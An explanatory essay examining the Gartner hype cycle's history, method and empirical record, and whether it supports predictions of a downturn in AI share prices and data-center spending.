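# The Gartner hype cycle and the case for an AI market downturn

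## Hype, expectations and share prices

The Gartner hype cycle is a chart of how expectations of a new technology change over time. Gartner, an American research company, introduced it in 1995. The curve climbs to a peak, drops into what Gartner calls a trough of disillusionment, and then partly recovers as the technology comes into ordinary use. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a boom in AI, and commentators have since used the chart to argue that if AI has passed its peak of publicity, AI shares and spending on AI data centers are due for a fall.

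A fall in AI share prices would affect much of the American stock market. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from around a quarter in 2022, according to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). But neither axis of Gartner's chart measures prices or profits, so using it to predict share prices takes several further steps of reasoning.

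### Gartner and its clients

Gideon Gartner and David Stein founded Gartner in 1979 to analyze the computer industry for people who bought and sold hardware. The company had revenue of $6.5 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. About $5.1 billion of that came from research and advice, and most of the rest from conferences and consulting. It advised more than 13,000 organizations. The typical client runs an IT department and has to decide which technologies to buy and when. Other clients run finance, personnel or supply chains.

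Gartner also advises technology vendors on which products to back and how to price them, so it earns money from companies that sell AI as well as from companies that buy it. This may bias the hype cycle, but it's hard to say in which direction. Vendors presumably want their products to look promising, while a company that sells guidance benefits when its customers feel unsure. Most of these clients want help with buying or selling technology, which is a different problem from deciding whether a share is too expensive.

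### Why a share price can fall when profit has not

A share is a claim on the cash that a company will generate for its owners in future years. Investors count a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today, because they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime and because the dollar may never arrive. The yearly return they demand for holding a particular share is its required return. If a company's cash flow grows at a steady rate forever, the discounted value of all those future years adds up to a short formula:

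price = next year's cash flow / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose investors expect a company to generate $5 of cash flow per share next year, expect that to grow by 6% a year, and require a return of 10%. The price is 5 / (0.10 − 0.06), or $125. If they lower their growth forecast to 5%, the price becomes 5 / (0.10 − 0.05), or $100. The price falls by a fifth, though current profit and the forecast for next year are unchanged. With growth still at 6%, next year's expected cash flow would have to drop from $5 to $4 to lower the price by the same amount.

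The fall is so large because most of the value lies far in the future. Only about $39 of the original $125 comes from the first ten years. The same cut in expected growth lowers the price of a fast-growing company by a larger percentage. With the same $5 and 10%, a cut from 2% to 1% lowers the price by 11%, while a cut from 8% to 7% lowers it by a third.

The required return matters as much as growth. Raising it from 10% to 11%, with growth still at 6%, also takes the price from $125 to $100. Investors disillusioned with AI may forecast lower profits or demand more compensation for risk, and either change lowers the price. But a general rise in interest rates can produce the same fall without anybody thinking worse of AI. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) reported that, in the fall of 2026, the Iran war and oil prices had sent bond yields to their highest in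 more than 20 years and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates again.

The formula fails if growth matches or exceeds the required return. It also fails if next year's cash flow is negative, so analysts can't apply it directly to an AI company that spends more than it takes in. They usually forecast such a company's cash flow year by year until the company stabilizes, and apply the formula only to the years after that. All of the company's value then comes from the later years, so its price is, if anything, more sensitive to changes in the forecast.

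The Bank of England points to three assumptions behind current share prices, and investors could lower their forecasts for AI if any of them fails. Companies have to finish the data centers, which need chips, electricity and water. AI has to be reliable and cheap enough for businesses to adopt it widely. Outside investors and lenders have to keep supplying money. The hype cycle could affect share prices through the second assumption, because disappointed buyers adopt more slowly. The Bank notes that revenue may lag even when the technology works, since businesses take time to build confidence in it.

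### Hype, bubbles, corrections and crashes

Hype is publicity that promises more than a technology has yet done. A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what reasonable forecasts of future profits support, usually followed by a crash. A technology can attract a lot of hype without a bubble, for instance if investors ignore the publicity or if no listed company depends on the technology.

Bubbles are hard to identify at the time because identifying one depends on judging which expectations are reasonable. In the example above, $125 was a bubble price if nobody had good grounds for expecting 6% growth, but not if 6% was a sensible forecast and bad news arrived later. The price falls to $100 in both cases, so a fall in AI shares doesn't by itself prove that they were in a bubble.

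A correction is a fall of 10% or more in a share index from a recent high. A crash is a much deeper fall, usually a fast one. It has no agreed threshold, so researchers who count crashes have to choose their own. The Bank of England tested a scenario in which American shares lose 45% over six quarters and called it a "sharp equity market correction", though most people would call it a crash.

### Four things that can fall

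Someone who says AI is heading for a trough might mean that the media will lose interest, business buyers will be disappointed, companies will cut investment spending, or share prices will drop. Each of these can happen without the other three.

Media attention can fade because a technology has become normal. Google searches for "cloud computing", a rough proxy for public attention, peaked in the early 2010s and then declined. Businesses kept moving their work to the cloud, and Amazon and Microsoft kept building data centers while their shares rose.

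Buyers can be disappointed with AI during a boom. The payments company Klarna relied heavily on AI to cut customer service costs. In 2025 its chief executive acknowledged that this had gone too far and announced plans to hire people (Stringham, 2026, *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*). AI spending and AI share prices both rose that year. Klarna is only one buyer, though, and widespread disappointment might have had more effect on both.

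Investors thought that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was spending too much before it cut its capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as data centers) from about $32 billion in 2022 to about $28 billion in 2023. Its share price nearly tripled in 2023, while its advertising revenue grew and public interest in AI soared. Stringham cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which a record net 38% of fund managers said that companies were overinvesting in AI. A similar cut could therefore raise the share price of the company that makes it, while hurting its chip suppliers.

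In early 2025, share prices fell even as media interest in AI surged and spending kept growing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model, and investors wondered whether AI needed so many expensive chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its value in a day. Ma recounts that earnings continued to climb and stocks later rose to new records.

Investment spending is also different from fundraising. Minevich (2026) reports in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* that global AI funding fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. These figures measure money raised by AI companies, and a few huge deals can swing a quarter's total. Expected spending rose for at least part of that period. In December 2025, analysts expected the largest data center owners to invest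 under $600 billion in capital projects in 2028; by July 2026, according to the Bank of England, they expected over $1 trillion.

### Who pays whom

Most of the money in the AI market passes through four kinds of company. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and sell the leading models. Hyperscalers, usually listed as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, own the largest fleets of data centers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips and often borrow to buy them. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, supply the hyperscalers and neoclouds.

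| Who pays | Whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers and businesses | AI labs and hyperscalers | Subscriptions and usage fees |
| AI labs | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | Computing power |
| Hyperscalers and neoclouds | Chipmakers, builders and power companies | Chips, buildings and electricity |
| Lenders | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and data center developers | Loans and bonds, to be repaid with interest |
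| Shareholders and private investors | AI labs and other AI companies | Newly issued shares |
| Chipmakers and hyperscalers | AI labs and neoclouds | Ownership stakes, often alongside supply contracts |

Customers are the only group in the table who don't expect their money back. Hyperscalers also have profits from advertising, shopping and software, which for years covered their construction costs. According to the Bank of England, that changed in 2025, when the investment that AI companies needed outgrew the cash they generated.

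Circular deals, the last row of the table, make the market unusually hard to interpret. Quartz (2026) reported a warning about them from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In a typical deal, a chipmaker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI lab, and the lab commits to buying chips or computing power for years. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of these deals, traces one example. In October 2026, the Japanese investment company SoftBank sent OpenAI $10 billion that it had raised by selling bonds. OpenAI uses such money to buy chips from Nvidia, which owns shares in OpenAI, and to pay data center rent to an energy company affiliated with SoftBank. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations on a data center campus for OpenAI in Ohio.

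Lee reports that, in a BIS count covering 1,246 AI firms, 55.2% of the investment they received from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI firms. The investor and recipient also had a supply relationship in 16.1% of these cases, which made up 46.4% of the value, so the circular deals tend to be the big ones. Headline figures for individual deals need some caution because many are letters of intent rather than contracts, as Francis notes in *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online map of the deals.

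Circular deals can be legitimate. A supplier with spare cash may sensibly invest in a customer whose growth it can observe directly, and the customer does use the chips. Minevich grants that such deals can produce real growth. The worry is that they make independent demand look stronger than it is, and that if a customer failed, its supplier would lose both sales and its investment.

### The downturn argument

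With these pieces in place, the case for a downturn looks like this:

1. Expectations of AI are inflated: they run ahead of what the technology can deliver in the near term.
2. Inflated expectations fall, as the hype cycle depicts.
3. AI companies lose money and need new funds to keep going.
4. Much of the data center building rests on debt.
5. So a fall in expectations will cut funding, then spending, and bring down share prices.

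Few people set out all five steps. Stringham uses the hype cycle to explain why investors have become skeptical, but expects the skepticism to improve AI projects rather than end the boom. Minevich focuses on the financing instead of the chart, arguing that the technology will keep advancing while many of its backers lose money.

Premises 3 and 4 hold much more for some companies than for others. Nvidia is highly profitable. Most of the hyperscalers have low debt relative to their size and high credit ratings, according to the Bank of England, so they could probably keep building through a period of bad news. AI labs and neoclouds have less room to do so. But hyperscalers are borrowing much more than they did. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report, gives the Bank's November estimate that their AI-related bond sales will more than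 double in 2026 to over $305 billion. The Bank added that the hyperscalers' commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, a scenario close to step 5.

The argument is probably weakest in its use of the word "expectations", which changes meaning between premise 2 and step 5. In premise 2 it refers to what the press and potential users hope a technology will do. Step 5 holds only if investors lower their profit forecasts or demand a higher return. Users' disappointment will affect a share price only if it reduces expected profits below what investors had already assumed. If investors had expected a slow, uneven rollout, a trough of disillusionment could pass without moving the price much.

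Premises 3 and 4 don't depend on the hype cycle, so someone who thinks the chart is worthless could still expect a downturn, for example because higher interest rates make the debt too expensive. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management whom Ma quotes, takes a similar position. He dismisses the past three years of warnings about AI shares because the market reached new highs after each one. But he doubts that companies across the industry can keep financing themselves indefinitely as rates rise, and he says he doesn't know whether rates have already reached the breaking point or would have to rise another quarter or half of a percentage point.

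## How the Gartner hype cycle works

Jackie Fenn drew the first hype cycle in 1995, soon after joining Gartner as an analyst. She had noticed that interest in new technologies tended to rise, fall and then recover. She sketched the pattern as a line, named its stages, and marked where some current technologies stood on it. Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022), a cartoonist's blog post, reproduces the 1995 chart, which shows wireless communications and the "information superhighway" near the peak, and virtual reality and video conferencing on their way down to the trough.

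Fenn published the chart as a one-off research note, but clients at conferences asked her if she would update it, and other Gartner analysts began plotting the technologies in their own fields. Interest grew further after one of these analysts used it in 1999 to forecast trouble for e-business. Mark Raskino, Fenn's co-author on the 2008 book *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, says in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that they have refined it over the years. Gartner now makes more than 100 such charts a year, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*.

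### What Fenn drew on

The stage names draw partly on *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's 17th-century religious allegory, whose hero has to cross places like the Slough of Despond. Fenn also drew on two ideas from economics, Kondratiev waves, which are supposed rises and falls in the world economy lasting about half a century, and Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new industries grow by destroying old ones. Unlike economic waves, which repeat, Fenn's line levels off after a single boom, bust and recovery, so it isn't really a cycle despite its name.

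The closest precursor is a magazine article by Howard Fosdick, an independent consultant, called *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (Fosdick, 1992). Fosdick drew two curves for the same technology, one showing how useful it was to corporate IT departments and the other how much publicity it received. He suggested measuring publicity by counting trade press articles, conferences and the like. Publicity peaked well before usefulness. His example was DB2, IBM's database program, which IBM announced in 1983 and released in 1985. Publicity was heaviest between those two dates, but DB2 wasn't usable until 1987. By 1990 it dominated its market.

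Fosdick attributed the gap to incentives. The trade press needs striking headlines. Audiences pay to hear about trends, so an analyst can't make a living from talks on mature products. Vendors attach the latest buzzwords to whatever they sell. Fosdick acknowledged being unable to verify the curves with numbers.

Fosdick has since complained that Gartner adopted the idea, often without giving credit. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), Gartner's guide to the chart, mentions Fosdick once, in a parenthesis. Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrency, makes the more serious complaint that promoters of failing technologies, above all blockchain, cite Gartner's curve as proof that success must follow. The curve includes the recovery from the start, whereas Fosdick never presumed that a technology would go on to succeed and told readers to look for companies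 already using it.

### Two curves in one line

Fenn and Raskino's book describes the hype cycle's line as a combination of two curves. A bell curve represents enthusiasm, which surges on early publicity and then drops. An S-curve represents the technology's performance, which improves slowly at first, then steadily, and then levels off. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) treats these as two underlying theories, which seems right because either could be true without the other.

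A made-up example shows how the two curves produce a trough. Suppose enthusiasm and performance each have a score, and the height of the line is their sum. (Linden and Fenn give no formula, so this is only an illustration.)

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm | 10 | 50 | 80 | 35 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance, if it arrives late | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
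| Performance, if it arrives early | 10 | 30 | 45 | 53 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Line with late performance | 10 | 52 | 85 | 45 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Line with early performance | 20 | 80 | 125 | 88 | 65 | 55 | 55 |
| Line with no performance | 10 | 50 | 80 | 35 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If performance comes late, the line drops to 30 in year 5 and then recovers, because enthusiasm fades before the technology has caught up. If performance comes early, the line falls from the peak to the plateau without a trough. If the technology never works, the line falls to zero and stays there. In all three cases the line climbs for three years and then falls, so an observer at the peak can't tell from the line alone which case applies.

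Adding enthusiasm and performance together also requires a common unit, which nobody has. Linden and Fenn attribute the early part of the curve mainly to speculation in the media, and the later part to better products and growing adoption. Two technologies at the same height on opposite sides of the trough may therefore have little in common. Linden and Fenn add that each technology has its own scale, so a specialized technology such as mesh networking may get less publicity at its peak than one with a broad market.

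Gartner has also changed what the height of the line means. In 2003 the vertical axis was labelled "visibility", but in the notes to Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese edition of its AI chart, the axis measures expectations. A scandal makes a technology more visible but lowers what people expect of it, so it should raise the old line and lower the new one. Visibility is also easier to measure, since anyone can count articles, while measuring expectations requires deciding whose expectations count and then asking those people or guessing. The five stages are the same under both labels, which suggests that the shape didn't come from measuring either one.

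### The five stages

Linden and Fenn give markers for each stage. Adoption here means the share of the technology's target audience that uses it.

| Stage | Products | Funding | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | Laboratory prototypes | First venture capital for startups | None |
| Peak of inflated expectations | First generation: expensive, with a lot of customization | Early investors may sell | Almost none |
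| Trough of disillusionment | Improved versions that respond to early complaints | Second and third rounds of venture capital | Under 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | Second and third generations | Later rounds, for marketing and sales | From under 5% to about 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Ready to use "out of the box" | Not specified | About 30% and rising fast |

What Gartner now calls the innovation trigger can be a breakthrough, a public demonstration or even a press release that starts people talking. The first products appear on the way up to the peak. They are usually specialized or hard to use, and vendors charge a lot for them to recover their research costs. Bluetooth headsets cost $200 in 2002, though Linden and Fenn expected the chips inside to eventually cost about $5. A few aggressive companies run pilots, working closely with the vendor.

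At the peak, startups crowd in to take advantage of the publicity. More companies look into the technology, but most don't act. Customers push the early products to their limits, the problems become public, and the press turns negative. Linden and Fenn say this happened to web services in 2002 and to biometrics (fingerprint readers and similar devices) in 2003.

In the trough, the media lose interest and publish only a few cautionary tales, and many vendors merge or fail. But trials continue, and the remaining vendors fix what early users complained about. Gartner now adds that investment continues only if these vendors improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters. On the slope, a wider range of companies works out what the technology is good for, while conservative ones stay wary. The plateau starts at about 30% adoption, when growth is fastest.

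These markers put the peak very early in a technology's life, since adoption is still well under 5% when the slope begins. By this standard, a technology that a third of its intended users already rely on has reached the end of the curve, even if the press is still debating it.

The chart stops at the start of the plateau. After that, according to Linden and Fenn, publicity nearly disappears and only a few specialist magazines still cover the technology. The decline in Google searches for cloud computing fits this description.

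Linden and Fenn divide companies that buy technology into aggressive (Type A), moderate (Type B) and conservative (Type C). They advise even Type A companies to adopt a technology before the trough only if it's strategically important. They recommend that technology planners start looking during the trough, because solid products are emerging and other companies have already made the expensive mistakes. To rank possible purchases, they recommend tools other than the hype cycle, such as scorecards.

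### Investors and the "microbubble"

When Linden and Fenn tell companies not to invest in a technology just because of the hype, "invest" means buying and installing it. They also discuss financial investors, mainly venture capitalists, who fund startups in exchange for a share of the company. The climb toward the peak is a good time for venture capitalists to enter, before valuations are highest, and at the peak they may want to sell. Then what Linden and Fenn call the "microbubble" bursts, and stakes in the startups become fairly cheap, which may attract later-stage investors.

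This is about as close as the chart comes to forecasting asset prices. Linden and Fenn offer no price data for it, and it concerns a small part of the market, since the vendors at the peak are mostly startups and other small firms. Many of them presumably depend on a single technology. If they fail, a broad share index may hardly move. A fall in today's largest AI companies would affect the index much more. Gartner states in its standard notice that it doesn't provide investment advice and that nobody should use its research as such.

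### Speeds and exceptions

Linden and Fenn estimated that a "normal" technology takes five to eight years to go through the whole curve. Gartner now says that three to five years is common, and that some innovations drop off the curve before reaching the end.

"Fast-track" technologies take two to four years to mature. They tend to be valuable and simple to use, run on existing infrastructure, and have the support of several strong vendors. Linden and Fenn give instant messaging and text messaging as examples. People adopted both with little publicity, so the technologies skipped the peak and the trough, and many companies didn't notice how quickly they had matured.

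"Long-fuse" technologies take one or two decades to move through the hype cycle, as email and the internet did. Some need advances in basic science, and others need new infrastructure, new regulations or scarce skills. Another warning sign of a long fuse is a science-fiction-style fascination that runs far ahead of what the technology can do. Linden and Fenn gave AI as an example of this in 2003, and listed it among technologies that seem to be "perpetually emerging".

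They also called AI a "phoenix", a technology that repeatedly goes through enthusiasm and disillusionment. Phoenixes usually move very slowly because they face fundamental problems of method. An outside event or a few prominent articles can set off a new round. A rise in interest after a fall is not always a recovery, since even an ordinary technology may have several bursts of empty hype before serious growth begins, or a second, smaller peak just as it starts up the slope.

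"Ghost" technologies basically work, but too few people want them. They stay in the trough until they become obsolete or return, often as part of another product. Linden and Fenn listed video on demand as an example, but streaming later became one of the main ways people watch television, which shows how hard it is to recognize a ghost. "Extinct" technologies disappear before reaching the plateau, typically because a competitor overtakes them, as digital high-definition television did with analog.

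A technology can also shrink to a niche. Linden and Fenn say this happened to several AI techniques that were hyped in the 1980s, including expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Fosdick had described expert systems more favorably in 1992, as a useful addition to programmers' tools. AI therefore appears in the 2003 guide as a long-fuse technology, a phoenix and, in some of its older forms, a niche product.

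Fifteen years before the 2018 version of Gartner's guide, Linden and Fenn had already allowed that technologies could go extinct. The guide's "obsolete before plateau" category is therefore not the late admission of failure that Gerard takes it to be. Gerard's broader point still holds, because the chart has only one line, and that line shows a recovery.

### How analysts place a technology

Linden and Fenn say that analysts place each technology on the curve by agreeing on its hype and maturity. Analysts rely more on hype early on, when little else is known, and more on evidence of performance and adoption later. The same technology can be in different places on different charts. In 2003, for example, speech recognition might have been on the slope in call centers but still in the trough on desktop computers.

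Pollock and Williams, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, have studied how the Gartner hype cycle works in practice. *Hype not noise* introduces their book, *After Hype*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2026. Pollock's *Appendix Research Design and Methods* reports that the research included more than 140 interviews between 2009 and 2024, more than 26 of them with current and former Gartner analysts. The researchers also interviewed Fenn and obtained eight internal documents on the chart's methodology.

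Each dot on a chart may have a different owner, an analyst who covers that technology. A chart usually has three or four named authors, who ask the owners where each dot belongs and whether it has moved since the previous year. One analyst said that 50 or 60 people might argue over a typical chart, and that 400 had a role in some. This analyst would own four or five dots on a chart with 25.

The owners use forecasts of a technology's impact and market penetration, vendor briefings, and examples of how customers use it. They also ask Gartner's clients about their plans and look at press coverage and Google Trends. Colleagues then challenge the placement and demand evidence, which can be hard to find. Nobody described a formula for turning all this into a position, and one analyst called the result a "judgment call".

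The analysts admitted to several biases, though argument among colleagues probably catches some errors. They tend to think their field is more advanced than it is. Less experienced analysts feel they ought to move their dots every year, even without evidence of wider adoption. Others keep a favorite technology on the chart for too long, so Gartner introduced a three-year limit to make room for new ones. Analysts train newcomers to "remember the smartphone", which many in the industry had dismissed. Gerard notes that the smartphone appeared on the slope in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak.

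One analyst told the researchers that Gartner never moves a dot backward, because that would amount to admitting a mistake. If a dot is too far along, the analysts leave it in place until the market catches up. However, Gartner moved two technologies backward on its 2024 AI chart, and Gartner (2026) mentions others that it "repositioned" this year, without saying in which direction. If analysts generally avoid moving dots backward, the charts will make progress along the curve look smoother than it was. A test of the curve that relies on Gartner's past placements would then partly measure this habit rather than how technologies progressed.

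### Whether a placement moves the market

Gartner's analysts assume that their charts affect the industry they cover. They said some vendors change their plans after seeing a technology's position on a chart, for example by speeding up one product or cutting back on another. One analyst described large American banks that used the charts to help decide how to spend their innovation budgets. When Gartner dropped "big data" from a chart, some people in that business were mortified, and commentators wondered whether the technology was progressing more slowly than expected.

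This influence could make a placement self-fulfilling. If clients take "peak" as a reason to wait, they buy less, sales disappoint, and the technology slides toward the trough partly because Gartner put it at the peak. But it could also have the opposite effect. Clients who discount the publicity early have less to be disappointed about later, so the trough may be shallower, and a placement in the trough may attract companies that have learned to see it as a good time to buy.

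The evidence for this comes mostly from analysts' accounts of their own importance. The researchers spoke to many people on the vendors' side but had limited contact with the companies that use the charts to choose technology. They didn't compare sales or share prices before and after a placement on a chart. The charts plausibly affect some budgets and product plans, but there is much less reason to think they move the share price of a company like Nvidia, which thousands of financial analysts and investors follow directly.

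### What would show a placement to be wrong

If Gartner puts a technology at the peak and interest in it never falls, Gartner could say it was on the fast track. If interest falls and doesn't come back, the technology is a ghost, or extinct if a rival has replaced it. If interest recovers and then collapses again, the technology is a phoenix. If 15 years go by without much progress, it has a long fuse. Each label fits some real cases, but together they cover almost every possible history, so it's hard to imagine a history that would count against the general pattern.

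The exceptions would be less of a problem if analysts could identify them beforehand. Linden and Fenn list indicators for this purpose, and some, such as dependence on new infrastructure, are easy to check. But Linden and Fenn concede that the fastest technologies are difficult to detect in advance.

Individual placements are easier to test because some of the markers are numerical. Gartner would be wrong to put a technology on the plateau if 8% of its target audience used it, and wrong to put it at the peak if 40% did. A forecast that a technology will mature within five years is wrong if the technology hasn't matured by then. One analyst recalled complaints from clients who had bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to advance at a certain speed, but it then languished. Gartner could still sometimes avoid failing these tests, because Linden and Fenn allow a technology's target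 audience to change as it develops. A fair test would have to fix the audience and the deadline at the start.

Linden and Fenn also write that "most technologies will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. "Most" and "inevitably" are in tension, and Gartner has kept the weaker part of the claim. *Gartnerのハイプ・サイクルを理解する* (Horiuchi, 2024), a Japanese edition of the guide, still says that most innovations go from inflated expectations through disillusionment to mainstream adoption. Researchers have tested this claim by following large numbers of technologies over time.

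Fenn tells critics who judge the chart by its predictions that it is a mirror held up to reality, not a prophecy, and that booms and busts go back at least as far as tulips and railroads. The chart is reasonable as a description of something that often happens, but Gartner doesn't sell it only as a description. On its methodology page, Gartner promises clients a view of how a technology "will evolve over time". *A model for picking technology winners?*, a review of Fenn and Raskino's book, reports that the book claims to offer managers a proven way to anticipate the future of innovation in their industry.

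The case for an AI downturn depends on the chart working as a forecast. If AI's position just past the peak only records what Gartner's analysts think of AI now, the claim that a trough comes next needs separate evidence.

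## Do technologies follow the curve?

Probably only a minority of technologies follow the curve. In an August 2024 article, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go through the whole sequence of breakthrough, excitement, despondency and wide adoption. Many others come into wide use without a collapse. Of the technologies that do fall into the trough of disillusionment, it estimated that six in ten don't rise again.

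These figures weaken the argument of anyone who cites the chart to promise a recovery, as blockchain promoters do. The case for an AI downturn depends only on the fall, so the share of technologies that enter the trough at all is more relevant to it.

### How often a technology enters the trough

The Economist's two estimates allow a rough calculation. Every technology that completes the cycle passes through the trough. If six in ten of those that enter never recover, four in ten do, so:

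share that completes the cycle = share that enters the trough × 0.4

If 20 out of 100 technologies enter the trough and recover, and those 20 are 40% of all that enter it, then 50 enter it (20 / 0.4) and 30 of them don't recover. The other 50 either catch on without a slump or never attract enough interest for a slump to follow.

This calculation holds only if The Economist counted the same set of technologies for both shares. If the fifth refers to all breakthrough technologies and the six in ten to some narrower group, the result is meaningless. The calculation also assumes that every technology that rises again reaches wide adoption. If only three-quarters did, two-thirds of all technologies would have to enter the trough. "Perhaps a fifth" is also approximate. Using 15% instead puts the share that enters the trough at 38%, and using 25% puts it at 63%.

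Half also understates the chance that a technology will fall once it has peaked, because it counts technologies that never peaked. If 70 of 100 technologies had peaked, the 50 that fell would be 71% of them. We can't tell from The Economist's two figures how many peaked, so half is only a minimum.

Researchers who look for peaks in hindsight will always find that a decline followed, because a high point counts as a peak only if it did. A fair test of the forecast has to use peaks that somebody identified at the time.

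### Twenty years of Gartner's charts

Gartner's analysts call peaks as they happen, and Michael Mullany checked how those calls turned out. Mullany, a venture capitalist who had earlier marketed software for VMware and Netscape, looked for a useful retrospective of the hype cycle in 2016 and found none, so he wrote one that year. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* compares where technologies sat on Gartner's annual emerging-technology charts, which had featured more than 200 of them since 1995, with what happened to them later.

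Few of the technologies went through an identifiable hype cycle. Gartner also missed the early stages of most of the important technologies that people adopted after 2000. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, the summary by Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, concludes that Gartner's predictions held up "Not that well." The technologies on the 1995 chart had varied outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organizing software, became so common that hardly anyone remarks on it. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition seemed nearly finished but took decades more to mature.

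Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", in a passage Gerard quotes. This is consistent with The Economist's estimate that only a fifth of technologies complete the cycle. But the two counts may cover many of the same technologies, so together they are weaker evidence than two separate samples would be. Mullany also did the work alone, and someone else might have classified the borderline cases differently.

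According to Mullany, two biases explain why so many people find the curve convincing even though so few technologies follow it. People unconsciously remember their predictions as more accurate than they were, and they remember the technologies that succeeded, which are all around them, better than the ones that failed. The second bias would mostly make recoveries seem more common than they are. Many people remember that the internet recovered after the dot-com crash, but few can name a technology from the same years that didn't.

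### Smaller and closer studies

Steinert and Leifer studied a narrower sample in more detail. They combined Gartner's hype cycle reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009 and examined how Gartner had treated each of the 46 technologies covered. They then tested Gartner's results for three ways of generating electricity: tidal power, solar panels, and plants that turn coal into gas before burning it. For each, they counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure users' interest.

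They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach". They urged Gartner to adopt an explicit mathematical model, so that measurements would determine a technology's position on the curve.

Steinert returned to the question with another colleague in *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016). They searched Gartner's own records for evidence that hype cycles occur and found "incongruences" in its reports. The two papers share an author and both rely on Gartner's records, so they aren't fully independent. Dedehayir and Steinert didn't dismiss hype itself, and suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within the life-cycle curves that researchers already use, with or without Gartner's model.

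Part of the reason is that different groups may go through different hype cycles. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, explain that early adopters tend to read technical publications, while late adopters follow the mainstream media. Hype about a technology could therefore peak among engineers years before it peaks in newspapers, and a researcher who counted only newspaper articles would misdate the engineers' peak.

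The energy study is stronger evidence against Gartner's charts than against the curve itself. It covers only seven annual reports, from 2003 to 2009. Power plants take years to plan and build, and even a "normal" technology needs five to eight years by Gartner's original estimate, so many of the 46 technologies could not have completed the curve in that period. News articles and searches also measure attention rather than expectations. The incongruences that Dedehayir and Steinert found are a more serious problem for Gartner, because they suggest that its charts don't reliably record where technologies were.

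van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared case studies of three hyped technologies: internet telephony, gene therapy (treating disease by altering a patient's genes) and high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at less extreme cold than older ones. They describe a hype pattern by how far enthusiasm rises, how far it then breaks down, and how long the episode lasts. They concluded that the patterns "vary a lot", and that how well a field copes with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. Hopes for a single product may collapse, for example, while hopes for the wider field survive.

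The researchers chose these three cases because people had hyped them, so the cases can't show how common hype cycles are. But the cases vary enough that, even if a fall is likely, the curve is little help in predicting how deep it will be or when it will end.

Gene therapy also shows how much the date of a test matters. A patient died in an American trial in 1999, and the United States still hadn't approved a gene therapy by 2013, when van Lente and colleagues published. It approved its first in 2017. A researcher counting failures in 2013 might have included gene therapy. Some of the technologies that The Economist counted as fallen may also recover, so six in ten is probably a bit high as an estimate of permanent failure.

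The study most favorable to the curve examined what people said about a technology instead of how often the press mentioned it. According to Shi and Herniman, Alkemade and Suurs collected several thousand public statements about three alternative fuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. They classified each statement by whether it was positive or negative, how specific it was, how far ahead it looked, and who made it. All three fuels showed signs of a hype cycle. Positive statements far outnumbered negative ones, and their number rose and fell much like the curve. For natural gas and hydrogen, specific or short-term statements increased rapidly, dropped sharply, and became consistently common only several years later.

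This study comes about as close as any to measuring expectations directly, but it covers one sector in one small country, again with technologies that had generated excitement. Studies like this are strong evidence that hype cycles happen, though the broader counts suggest that they are not usual.

### What Gartner leaves off its charts

Researchers who rely on Gartner's charts are limited by its decisions about what to include. The most damaging is probably its practice of dropping technologies without recording what became of them. A technology that disappears from the chart while in the trough may have failed, become part of another product, or been replaced on the chart by something more topical.

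The effect on the results can be large. Suppose 100 technologies enter the trough, and a researcher can establish that 30 recovered and 30 failed, while the other 40 vanished from the charts. The recovery rate is 30% if all the missing technologies failed, and 70% if they all recovered. Leaving them out gives 50%, which is right only if half of the missing ones recovered too. (These numbers are invented, but they show why a researcher has to follow each technology outside the charts as well.)

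Gartner also renames technologies. The "information superhighway" was near the peak in 1995, and the phrase has since fallen out of use. A researcher who tracked the name would record a failure, even though the technology it referred to, the internet, was among the greatest successes of the period. A new name can also hide a failure, if vendors move a disappointing product into a new category that starts again at the left of the chart.

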